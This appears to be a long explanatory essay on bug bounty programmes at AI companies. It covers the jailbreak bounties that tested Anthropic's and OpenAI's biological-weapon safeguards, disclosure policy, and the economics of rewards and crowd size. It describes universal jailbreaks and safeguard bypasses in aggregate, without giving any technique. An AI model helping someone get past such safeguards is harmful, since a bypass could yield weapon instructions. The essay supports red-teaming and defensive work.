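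That filter cost about 50% more to run, so the next two versions were designed mainly to save money. In the third version, a cheap filter screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a stronger one. In the production version, the first check costs almost nothing because it uses signals from inside the main model, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the single filter. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

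A jailbreak does not always give the attacker a fully capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of these attacks on a set of hard science questions, of which Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74% correctly. Its score fell to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. This did not reassure them much, because the gap suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce the model's performance less.

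Anthropic changed the terms for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with their rubrics. It increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks, cut those for narrower ones, and added a 5% bonus for each further answer with at least three quarters of the unrestricted model's detail. Instead of giving participants credits to pay for their use of the model, it gave them a dedicated free version, partly to prevent misuse. When counting attempts, Cunningham and colleagues left out users whose prompts the filters rarely blocked, in case they had joined for the free access.

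These are the most detailed results from any of the invite-only bounties. Anthropic still relies on its programme. A risk report from early 2026 lists the bounty, alongside monitoring and access controls, among the protections for models under its stricter safety standard. More recently, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, but it was discussing cyber misuse, not reporting a result from the biology bounty.

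### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) was the company's first test of this kind. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get ChatGPT Agent to answer all ten of its questions about biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work in a new chat, so participants could not use a long conversation to gradually weaken the model's safeguards. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI invited testers from a vetted list and took applications from others, who had to send a 150-word plan.

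OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September with the same prizes, but it also required that the winning prompt not trigger OpenAI's moderation. This makes the test harder but arguably more realistic, since a real attacker who triggered it might lose their account before getting through all the questions.

The third round opened in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex and had five questions, all on biology. The main prize was still $25,000, but there was no longer a $10,000 prize for using several prompts.

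OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 July that it was turning the bounty into an ongoing private programme, beginning with GPT-5.6. It raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, both for GPT-5.6 and for the rest of the GPT-5.5 testing, which would end on 27 July. Researchers can now apply at any time.

In its first three rounds, OpenAI promised the main prize only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. Anyone who found a different one later could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion, whereas Anthropic pays for each new one. This difference may matter as much as the size of the prize to a researcher deciding whether to spend 50 hours on a test, because a non-disclosure agreement makes it hard to know how far ahead other researchers are.

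None of the four announcements reports how an earlier round went, including how many people took part, how long they spent or whether anyone won. OpenAI also did not explain why it doubled the reward. A company might do so because nobody has claimed the prize and it wants people to try harder, or because it has learnt a lot from the winners and wants more of them. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcements which reason applies, and the two have very different implications for the safety of the model.

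### What it means when nobody wins

In 2025, Anthropic reported that no invited researcher had found a universal jailbreak. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed by the choice of goal, because he thought a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because they think the greatest danger comes from a non-expert who needs help with many consecutive steps and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that such a person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row would then be 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%.

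This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification. An attacker could also switch jailbreaks between steps or look up a missing step elsewhere, and someone who already has most of the expertise may need only one answer. So Willison has a point, although Anthropic did report the partial results in its paper and paid bounties for them.

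The difficulty of the test also depends on its questions. In the 2024 round, testers got the model to answer the easiest question in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four. A universal jailbreak has to work on every question, including the hardest, so a company could make its test much harder to win by adding one very hard question, without making its model any safer.

Luck could also explain why 198,000 attempts against the production safeguard on Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no universal jailbreaks. The old pair of filters had four in 695,000 attempts. If the new safeguard were no stronger, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.14 on average. Assuming they turn up at random, the probability of finding none would be e^(−1.14), or about 32%. The number of high-risk vulnerabilities is a little more encouraging. The old rate would predict 3.7, and researchers found one, though a result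 that low would still occur by chance about 12% of the time.

The same calculation makes the third safeguard look good. At the old rate, 569,000 attempts would produce 3.3 universal jailbreaks on average, and the probability of finding none would be about 4%. These figures are rough because one person's thousands of attempts are hardly independent, and the questions and rewards had changed. Still, a result like this would ordinarily be decent evidence of improvement.

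Yet expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that safeguard, with substantial effort and the help of automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote. The safeguard may well have been better than the old one, but more than half a million attempts by bounty hunters had not shown what a more skilled group could do, and another half a million might not have helped.

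I would therefore read a round without a winner as a measure of how much effort a jailbreak takes. It shows that a particular group, with particular tools and for a particular reward, did not get through in the time they had. That is useful to know, since many would-be attackers are less skilled and less patient than the participants, but it is much weaker evidence about attackers with more expertise or money. Computer Weekly reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found some way around the safeguards of every system it examined, although it also saw considerable progress.

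### Should these tests stay private?

A winning entry in one of these tests may contain instructions that would help someone build a weapon. The jailbreak itself may be more dangerous, because it is often just text. Anyone who has it can paste it into the model and ask their own questions until the company finds a fix. Companies therefore have good reason to choose participants carefully and to control what they do with their findings.

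These reasons are weaker grounds for limiting who may try. The model and its safeguards are usually already on sale, so an attacker can work on them without an invitation, at the risk of losing the account. The company withholds permission, the questions and the feedback from outsiders. The feedback is probably the most sensitive, because a grader can tell a non-expert which answers are right. Anthropic nevertheless gave the public an automated grader for a week in 2025. Secrecy makes more sense when the safeguard has not been released, as in several of Anthropic's rounds.

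Companies also have a practical reason to limit the number of testers, because somebody has to read their reports. On 2 September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI published joint advice, which AISI lists as *From bugs to bypasses*, on how far the methods companies use for software vulnerabilities could work for "safeguard bypasses", which include jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they welcomed the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic but warned that sorting and managing the reports could be expensive.

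The two agencies recommend that a company define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what counts as success. The company should look for weaknesses itself and address any it finds before launching the programme. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with a unique ID for each one. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a developer also needs mature security and disclosure processes first, because otherwise it may mishandle the bypasses that people report. The advice draws partly on AISI's experience as a judge in a public contest to attack AI agents.

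A fixed set of questions fits the first recommendation well. But the agencies also warned that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left several issues to further research, including how to judge the severity of a bypass, what to do about attacks that work on several companies' models, and how public and open these programmes should be.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue for opening up invite-only programmes. Both have experience of finding jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They object that a researcher who is not accepted, or who will not sign the non-disclosure agreement, has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons. They also object that the companies mark the submissions themselves, using rubrics that participants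 cannot see. A company that publicises how well its models survive outside tests has an incentive to mark strictly.

Some of this is overstated in Anthropic's case. The company has an email address for jailbreak reports, and since May 2025 it has also accepted reports of jailbreaks seen on public forums, if they are universal and concern biological threats. Participants in its recent rounds could study rubrics for the practice questions. But a researcher with a new and dangerous technique might reasonably want more than an email address, and a practice rubric is little help in a dispute over a $35,000 claim. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of another company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

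Anthropic has a more open arrangement for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can report one that works on Claude Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, though Anthropic does not pay for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly forced Anthropic to suspend access to the model within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities. They may be right, but a less cynical explanation is that software owners can often repair the flaws a jailbreak shows how to attack, while nobody can repair the human body's vulnerability to a pathogen that a jailbreak shows how to make.

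For biology, I find the case for independent checks stronger than the case for opening the tests to everyone. More testers would probably find more jailbreaks, but we can't tell how many more by comparing Anthropic's invited and open rounds, and the success of the experts who broke the third safeguard suggests that skill matters at least as much as numbers. Outsiders can check how companies grade submissions without the tests being open to everyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert, who could presumably work under the same confidentiality as everyone else. A company can also publish the number of participants, attempts and successful jailbreaks without revealing how the jailbreaks worked, as Anthropic did for its four safeguards.

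## From invited testers to open reporting

Since 7 May 2026, anyone who meets Anthropic's rules can earn a bounty for reporting an ordinary security vulnerability. Before then, people without an invitation could report such flaws but were not paid for them. Anthropic still chooses whom it will pay for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI opened its security bounty to everyone on the first day.

### How Anthropic opened its security bounty

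HackerOne keeps dated copies of a programme's rules, so most of the history can be traced. The copies for Anthropic's VDP (Anthropic, 2026) begin on 6 August 2024. The first rules read like an unedited template, with a section headed "Brand Promise" and a company called "Anthropic (VDP)". They barred researchers from discussing the programme or any flaw, even a repaired one, without permission. Private programmes typically set this condition, so Anthropic may have started the VDP with invited researchers, or it may just have left the template's wording in place.

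Two days later Anthropic announced its 2024 jailbreak test, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). So in August 2024 the company had an unpaid programme for flaws in its software and a paid, invitation-only one for flaws in its models' safeguards.

Anthropic wrote its own VDP rules that September and revised them five times before it closed the programme:

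| Date | What Anthropic changed in the VDP |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2024 | Replaced the template; covered its internet-facing systems, promised to acknowledge reports within three business days, and sent jailbreaks to a separate address |
| 27 September 2024 | Required researchers to test from accounts tied to their HackerOne identity |
| 25 October 2024 | Moved jailbreak reports to the address of its model bug bounty |
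| 14 February 2025 | Declared support for researchers' right to publish, if they agree the timing with Anthropic |
| 7 October 2025 | Required researchers to confirm that a report was their own work and to let Anthropic use and share it |
| 23 February 2026 | Required a working demonstration of every flaw, and warned that it might close false or theoretical reports from scanners or AI |
| 7 May 2026 | Stopped taking new reports |

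None of these versions offered payment. A paid security bounty presumably ran alongside the VDP for a while, since HackerOne starts every programme in private. But the bounty's published history begins on 7 May 2026 and does not show when the private stage started, how many researchers took part or what they found. Anthropic had clearly done some work beforehand, because on the first public day it already had a list of special cases for Claude Code, including the known flaws it was still repairing.

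Anthropic posted the rules of the public bounty at 19:06 UTC, and by 19:23 it had replaced the VDP's rules with a notice sending everybody to the bounty. Its staff would continue "as before" to triage reports they had already received through the VDP, but the notice did not offer to pay for them.

For most people, the change was that they could now be paid for their reports. In April 2026, someone without an invitation who found a way into one of Anthropic's servers could report it with much the same promise of safe harbour as today, but could expect only thanks. In June, they could expect a reward for reporting the same flaw, provided nobody else had reported it first.

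Anthropic carried over much of the old text, which may explain why the bounty excludes account takeovers. That exclusion seems odd in a paid programme, but it dates from the VDP rules of September 2024. Another copied line excludes widely known flaws in outside software if the patch is less than 30 days old, yet under a new line, Anthropic will decide case by case if the patch is less than seven days old. The two lines do not fit together well, and Anthropic appears to have added payment rules to an old list without fully revising it.

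The only reason the rules give for the bounty is that researchers help Anthropic improve its security "as our products reach a wider audience". Anthropic is still somewhat cautious with new products, and treats a feature released as a preview or beta as "non-core" for the first month.

Researchers in the public bounty may not tell anyone about a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can.

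### Companies that began in public

OpenAI (2023) announced its security bounty on 11 April 2023. Through Bugcrowd, it offered $200 to $20,000 for a valid report and invited security researchers, ethical hackers and "technology enthusiasts" from anywhere in the world. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* that hundreds of people had signed up and found 14 flaws by the next day.

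OpenAI limited what people could report instead of who could report it. Its launch rules, as quoted by TechTarget, excluded problems with the content of model answers unless they also had a verifiable effect on the security of a service. That probably kept out many complaints, since far more people can get a bad answer from ChatGPT than can break into a server. OpenAI has since added the public Safety bounty and the private biology bounties, so it has moved in roughly the opposite order to Anthropic.

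Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, shared a programme that already existed. Its security page sends researchers to "our public bug bounty program", which is the HackerOne bounty of the social network X, formerly Twitter. The same programme paid zhirinovskiy in 2022. By October 2024, X's rules excluded problems with AI models. In January 2025 X added that it would not accept reports about getting round the usage limits on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and in March it began sending people with model problems to xAI's safety address, from which Barton-Cooper later got only an automated reply. Sharing X's bounty gave xAI a public channel with experienced staff for ordinary security flaws, but no comparable channel for flaws in the models.

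The only broad survey suggests that most AI bounties are public. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covered 264 companies from lists of AI products kept by the market research firm Gartner. Of these, 40% ran a bounty, 16% had only a VDP, 8% offered just an email address or similar contact, and 36% had no public channel. Among companies that make foundation models, only 8% had no public channel.

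Ten of the 264 had private programmes, or about one in ten of those with a bounty. The true number is probably higher, because companies often keep such programmes secret. The survey also doesn't show how many of the public bounties began privately.

A company can also choose an option between invited testing and open reporting. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, written for the bounty platform Intigriti, describes four types of programme, ranging from public to private. One is a "registered" programme, which the company does not advertise but which any researcher with an account on the platform can see and join.

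### Why companies start small

A new bounty tends to get most of its reports early. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied the payments that 35 public programmes on HackerOne had made by February 2016. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of the launch and then declined slowly. On their fitted curve, a programme makes about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first. OpenAI's 14 flaws in a day fit this pattern, but Twitter's programme received reports at an almost constant rate.

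A company that opens its programme to everyone at once gets its heaviest load when its staff have the least practice. Starting with a few dozen invited researchers lets staff learn how long a report takes to check, which rules people misread and which engineers to call before thousands of people can send reports. They can also fix the obvious flaws early, which helps later researchers, who usually earn nothing for finding a flaw the company already knows about.

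Anthropic had not finished this last job when it opened its programme, as its warning about duplicate reports on Claude Code shows. But it had been handling unpaid reports from outsiders for 21 months, so it probably had more practice at triage than a company that launches a bounty without having taken outside reports before.

Cost is another reason for caution. Maillart and colleagues found that a programme's total payments grew faster than the number of bugs, with ten times as many bugs costing about 19 times as much. A likely reason is that bugs found later are harder to detect and earn higher rewards. A company that starts small can learn what its flaws will cost before it makes an open-ended offer.

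### Why they open

In the study by Maillart and colleagues, a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell quickly with each bug found. Total earnings rose, but not fast enough to compensate. The paper estimates expected payoff by multiplying the chance of reaching a given number of bugs by the money earned up to that point. Between the first bug and the tenth, this payoff dropped to about a third of its initial value within a single programme, but rose by about half across all programmes together. Researchers can therefore expect to earn more by moving to a new programme once they have found a few bugs in the old one.

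Maillart and colleagues explain this with an older theory of software testing. Each researcher's skills and habits expose certain flaws, and a researcher who has found those cannot easily find others. A private programme that keeps the same 50 people will therefore find flaws more slowly over time, even if its product still has many.

The company can replace invited testers only with people it has heard of, and it has to compete with other programmes for them. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' statistical analysis, each programme launched in a given month was associated with 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month.

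Opening a bounty to the public also helps people who find flaws by accident. A customer who notices that an AI company's website shows other people's invoices needs a way to report it without fear of a lawsuit, which a VDP provides. But when a company has an unpaid VDP and a private bounty, two people can report equally serious flaws and only one gets paid. The other may keep the next flaw quiet, publish it or sell it. A single paid programme gives everyone the same reason to go to the company first.

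Anthropic makes a similar argument about jailbreaks, although it has not opened its jailbreak bounty to the public. One of the programme's aims is to give people an incentive to report already-public jailbreaks through "one central legitimate channel".

### A simple model of discovery

How much a company gains by opening its programme to public reporting depends on how hard its flaws are to find. The following model illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

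Suppose that n researchers look for a flaw and that each finds it with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The average number of reports is np. Every report after the first is a duplicate, so the average number of duplicates is np minus the probability above. The table compares a private programme of 50 researchers with a public one of 500.

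| Chance that one researcher finds the flaw | Number of researchers | Chance that somebody finds it | Average duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 99% | 4 |
| 10% | 500 | Almost 100% | 49 |
| 1% | 50 | 39% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 500 | 99% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 500 | 39% | 0.1 |

The private programme is nearly certain to find an easy flaw, which one researcher in ten would find. The public one would add only duplicate reports, 45 more on average, and somebody would have to read each one. For harder flaws, the extra people greatly improve the chance of a find and create little extra work. This is a good argument for using a small group to clear out the easy flaws first, then opening the programme to the public to find the hard ones.

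The model also shows why a rise in reports is a poor measure of success. If every flaw in a product were of the 1% kind, ten times as many researchers would send ten times as many reports but find only about 2.5 times as many different flaws.

Even 500 researchers will probably miss the hardest flaw in the table. A company would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding it.

### Do more researchers find more flaws?

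The model assumes that researchers are equally able, search independently, and try equally hard however many others are searching. Real crowds don't meet any of these assumptions, and the differences can support either side of the argument.

Maillart and colleagues found that larger crowds found even more bugs than the model predicts. The number of bugs found in a programme grew as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with ten times as many researchers had about 12.6 times as many bugs. In the model, ten times as many people can find at most ten times as many flaws, and normally find fewer because newcomers rediscover some flaws that others have already reported. This limit holds even if the researchers have different skills, as long as the newcomers are similar as a group to the people already there.

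Something else must have produced the extra bugs. The programmes with the most researchers may also have had the most software to search, or paid the most, and either would attract researchers and lead to more discoveries. Maillart and colleagues also suggest that researchers attract one another, so each arrival sets off a burst of activity.

A more awkward problem is that the data consist of payments, so the study apparently counts only researchers who earned at least one. It would miss people who searched and found nothing. Since everyone counted would have found something, the number of bugs would rise almost automatically with the number of researchers. The study also includes no private programmes. It is decent evidence that busy bounties rely on many people, since no one researcher could find most of the bugs in a programme. It is much weaker evidence that a company with 50 invited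 testers would find 12 times as many bugs by admitting 500.

Researchers also differ greatly in how many bugs they find. Maillart and colleagues' fitted curve implies that only about two in every 100 researchers who found more than one bug in a programme found more than ten. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) argues that managers should learn what sort of people contribute, so they can reach the right ones instead of merely raising rewards. It also classes bug bounties as work that needs only a small crowd, which seems to conflict with Maillart and colleagues' case for a large one.

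The choice of whom to invite could matter a lot. Suppose instead that ten of the 500 researchers are specialists who each have a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, while the other 490 each have a 0.6% chance. The average is still about 1%. If a company invites 50 people, including all ten specialists, the chance that somebody finds the flaw is 92%. If it invites 50 people and misses every specialist, the chance is 26%. Opening the programme to all 500 gives 99%. A well-chosen private group is therefore almost as likely to find the flaw as all 500 researchers, but the company has to know who the specialists are. That may be feasible for a web application, where researchers have long public records. It is harder for a new kind of AI agent that nobody has much experience attacking.

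It is also doubtful that researchers search independently, because they read the same write-ups and run the same scanners, and so tend to find the same things. In an extreme case, the 500 might consist of 50 groups of ten, with everyone in a group searching in exactly the same way. The chance of finding a 1% flaw would then drop from 99% to 39%, as if there were only 50 researchers. When they did find it, ten or more reports would arrive together. On this view, a company gains more from researchers who search differently than from more researchers who search the same way. An open programme can attract people with different methods, but it does not guarantee them.

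Finally, people may try less hard in a bigger crowd. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) mathematically models bounties in which researchers first decide whether a search is worth the effort, and one randomly chosen finder gets the prize for each bug. It treats a private programme as a fixed number of invited people and a public one as a crowd that grows without limit.

Suppose the same rule applies in the simple model, and the reward is $10,000 for a flaw that each researcher has a 1% chance of finding. Each researcher would earn an average of $79 if 50 people searched, but only $20 if 500 did. If searching took $50 worth of each person's time, all 50 invited researchers would think it worthwhile, but people would stop joining the open programme at about 160, because any more would push the average below $50. Those 160 people would have an 80% chance of finding the flaw, which is twice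 the private programme's chance but well short of the 99% with 500 people.

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), another theoretical paper, calls this effect "incentive dilution". It concludes that a company should invite more researchers when its product faces a greater threat, but should choose them carefully rather than admit as many as possible. Maillart and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt that dilution is severe in practice, since researchers in the larger programmes found slightly more bugs each. However, the count would again leave out people who gave up without finding anything.

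A company can counteract dilution by paying more. To make the search worthwhile for all 500 people in the example, it would have to raise the reward to about $25,000, roughly the total value of their time.

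## What researchers do and how their reports are paid

Most people who report flaws for money do it in their spare time. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, describe the vast majority of researchers on HackerOne as part-timers and 27% as full-time students. Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It* reports HackerOne figures on nearly 1,700 researchers, about 14% of whom got at least 90% of their income from bounties. The top 7% of researchers sent in nearly 40% of the valid reports.

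### Who looks for flaws in AI products

A professional bounty hunter mainly knows how web applications fail. An AI company's login page or file storage can fail in the same ways as anyone else's, so a hunter can earn money from OpenAI's Security bounty without knowing much about language models. But more hunters are learning about AI. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) says that valid AI-related reports have risen by 210% since 2024, and that twice as many of the researchers it surveyed are concentrating on AI.

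A security firm can put several people on one product for weeks, and it may gain more from the publicity than from the bounty. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI paid experts at Parameter Labs $5,000 for a flaw that let an attacker read private chats. That would not cover a team's wages for long, but such a finding is good advertising for a security firm.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers of the company's bounties, reports that academics also take part. Google paid 632 people from 68 countries in 2023. A university group is perhaps the most likely to run the same attack several hundred times and count the successes, which is useful for flaws that appear only sometimes.

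OpenAI looks for biology specialists for its private tests, presumably because most bounty hunters cannot tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen is accurate enough to help someone. A biologist can judge this even without the security skills to find a missing permission check.

### From a suspicion to a repair

Suppose the homework assistant lets pupils share a conversation through a link, and a researcher suspects that the site doesn't check who opens it. Before she spends days investigating, she has to decide whether the programme is worth her time.

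Older programmes have fewer easy flaws left. Sridhar and Ng estimate that a programme older than three quarters of the others gets 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one older than only a quarter of them, other things being equal. That is a big difference, because the median programme gets just four. Researchers are more likely to find flaws in a recently launched feature, because fewer people have searched its new code.

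A researcher also risks earning nothing for reporting a flaw the company already knows about. The median time to resolve a report in Sridhar and Ng's data was 52 days, so a flaw that looks new to her may have been in the company's queue for weeks.

If she goes ahead, she opens two accounts of her own and treats one as the victim. Anthropic requires researchers to register test accounts with their HackerOne email address and to put their HackerOne name in every request they send, which helps its staff match the traffic to the report. She writes a harmless conversation in the victim account and tries to open it from the other, which shouldn't have access. If that works, she has shown that the flaw exists and should stop testing.

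Anthropic's rules forbid a researcher from opening strangers' conversations to show how bad the problem is. She may exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it exists, may not keep any data, and must say in the report if she came across any by accident. Stopping early can make it harder to argue for a high severity rating. She can still explain why the flaw probably affects everybody, for instance because the site numbers its links in order, and let the company's staff confirm it on their own system.

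Then she has to write it up. "Shared chats are not secure" would be useless to a triager. A good report names the accounts, lists each action in order, and describes the expected and actual results. Anthropic won't pay for a flaw that its staff can't reproduce from the report. Companies have reason to be strict. According to Sridhar and Ng, public programmes on HackerOne attract 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones on average, but about ten times as many invalid reports.

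Triagers often ask follow-up questions, such as whether the attack still works if the victim never shared the conversation. If it doesn't, it threatens fewer people and will probably earn less. Google's reviewers, for example, can reduce a reward because of limits on the attack or raise it for a well-written report. Most reports to Google never lead to a bug that a product team has to fix, though a single report occasionally leads to several. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports promptly but sets no deadline for deciding on them or paying.

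After the company fixes the flaw, the researcher repeats her steps and tries some obvious variations. For example, the conversation may no longer open on the website but still open in the phone app.

### Who gets paid under Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's rules mention only one sum, $100. They are mostly about which reports earn a bounty and how many bounties a researcher can claim.

When two people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays for the first report from which it can fully reproduce the flaw. If one researcher sends a two-line note about the shared chats on Monday and another sends complete steps on Tuesday, the second should get the money. This discourages rushed, vague reports, but someone who spends a week polishing a report may still lose to someone who wrote an adequate one in an afternoon.

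Anthropic also pays only once for each underlying cause. If the missing check exposes shared essays and quizzes as well as conversations, all three problems come from one flaw, and the researcher earns one bounty. Without this rule, people would split their findings into as many reports as possible. But usually only the company can see the code, so a researcher who thinks she has found three separate mistakes can do little to prove it.

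Anthropic labels features released as a preview or beta "non-core" for a month, which presumably means a lower reward for flaws found in them. This could lead researchers to delay their reports, which would leave people using the feature exposed in the meantime. If a core flaw paid twice as much, a researcher would earn more on average by waiting until the month was over, provided the chance that nobody else reported the flaw first was above one half.

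Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a change in its documentation, or for a flaw that a third party fixes with Anthropic coordinating. That is reasonable pay for an observation that took an hour to write up, but very little for a week's investigation.

### OpenAI's scale of November 2026

OpenAI has raised its security rewards twice. In March 2025 it increased the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. The second increase, which Clubic dates to 2 November 2026, affected many more reports. Help Net Security reported that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

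A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now has a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI then multiplies the base by up to three bonuses:

payment = base × priority × quality × loyalty

OpenAI pays a priority bonus for flaws in recent features, and it plans short campaigns for those features. The quality bonus rewards a clear report with a reliable demonstration, and the loyalty bonus grows over five tiers. In OpenAI's examples, the priority multiplier is 1.30 and the quality multiplier is 1.15. Neither Punto Informatico nor Clubic gives the loyalty multiplier, but dividing OpenAI's total of $171,925 by the base reward and the other two multipliers gives 1.15. The table shows the running total after each bonus.

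| Example | Base | After priority (1.30) | After quality (1.15) | After loyalty (1.15, implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-click takeover of a ChatGPT account | $30,000 | $39,000 | $44,850 | $51,577 |
| Exceptional flaw | $100,000 | $130,000 | $149,500 | $171,925 |

These are illustrations, and OpenAI says it has not paid anyone the larger sum. Few people are likely to qualify for every bonus. A newcomer who sends an excellent report of an account takeover in an older feature would get $34,500 at most, a third less than the example. That is still far more than the $6,500 that OpenAI says it used to pay for the same flaw. For exceptional flaws, the maximum base reward has not changed since 2025, so the whole increase in the top payout comes from the bonuses.

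OpenAI will apply the new ranges to reports it has not yet paid for and top up awards from the 30 days before the announcement.

The loyalty bonus favours people who already know the product. GitHub (2026) goes further by keeping a separate, higher pay scale for researchers with proven findings. Rewarding experienced researchers makes sense if experience with a product makes people better at finding its flaws, but it does little to attract a specialist who might find one important flaw and never come back.

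OpenAI's Safety bounty pays much less, with a maximum of $7,500 when it opened in March 2026, according to SecurityWeek. The private biology programme offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. An agent that forwards its user's private mail to a stranger could do as much harm as an account takeover. But if OpenAI's staff assign that flaw to the Safety bounty, the researcher who finds it might earn a quarter of the reward for an account takeover, before bonuses.

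### Does higher pay bring more or better reports?

Economists measure the response to a change in pay by its elasticity, which here is the percentage change in the number of flaws reported divided by the percentage change in pay. An elasticity of 1 would mean that doubling the pay doubles the number of flaws reported. Sridhar and Ng estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for a typical programme, using more than 50,000 valid reports that programmes on HackerOne received between August 2014 and January 2020. At the upper end of that range, doubling the bounties at a programme that gets four valid reports a month would bring in, on average, less than one extra report a month.

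They conclude that researchers care mostly about things other than money, such as experience and reputation, and that companies with small budgets can therefore benefit from a bounty. One of them worked for HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes to such companies. They also admit that their estimate of how strongly researchers respond to pay is probably too low, because they could not account for the severity of each flaw. Severe flaws earn more but are harder to find, so higher pay tends to go with fewer reports even if researchers respond strongly to money.

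In newer research, Wang and colleagues examined valuable flaws separately from the rest. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products (Tier 0) from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. The researchers compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, counting only confirmed vulnerabilities and excluding duplicates.

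| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 37 | About 50 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's, but the monthly rate of Tier 0 flaws rose tenfold, from six in the 18 months before the pay rise to 20 in the six months after. These small counts are why the interval is so wide. The result also depends on the definition of a valuable flaw. For flaws that Google's reviewers rated high or critical in severity, the elasticity was only 0.26. Tier describes how sensitive the target is, while severity describes the attack itself, so the pay rise may have done more to change where researchers looked than to make them find worse flaws there.

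After the increase, experienced researchers found fewer flaws overall but more Tier 0 and exceptional ones. The number of newcomers hardly changed. Most newcomers never find a real flaw, but a few very productive ones arrived after the increase and made a noticeable difference. This fits what HackerOne's programme managers had told Sridhar and Ng, that beginners mainly want exposure while the best researchers go where the pay is best.

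Some of the increase may have come from a separate cloud bounty that Google opened in October 2024. Wang and colleagues also measured pay as the average Google paid per flaw, which rises when researchers report more valuable flaws, even if the posted rewards stay the same. In two other Google programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although the posted rewards had not changed. The calculation may therefore overstate how much the posted rewards rose, and so understate how strongly researchers responded.

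Even so, the difference between the two elasticities affects which rewards are worth raising. A company that pays $1,000 each for 100 flaws spends $100,000. With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling every reward would get it 120 flaws at $2,000 each, or $240,000, so the 20 extra flaws would cost $7,000 apiece. At Google, each extra Tier 0 flaw cost about $17,600 by the same calculation, barely more than the new average payment of $16,626, assuming that the pay rise caused the increase. Raising the rewards for the most important targets therefore looks like a good deal, while raising every reward is an expensive way to get more reports.

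OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by late March 2025, when it raised its maximum reward to $100,000, and 409 vulnerabilities a year later. The rate rose from about nine a month to about 17, but OpenAI's range of products also grew in that year, and the totals don't show how serious the flaws were.

### What an hour of searching might earn

A researcher choosing between targets has to weigh the reward against the chance of getting it. Her expected income per hour is

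p × q × R / h

where p is the chance that she finds a valid flaw, q is the chance that nobody has reported it before her, R is the reward and h is the number of hours she spends.

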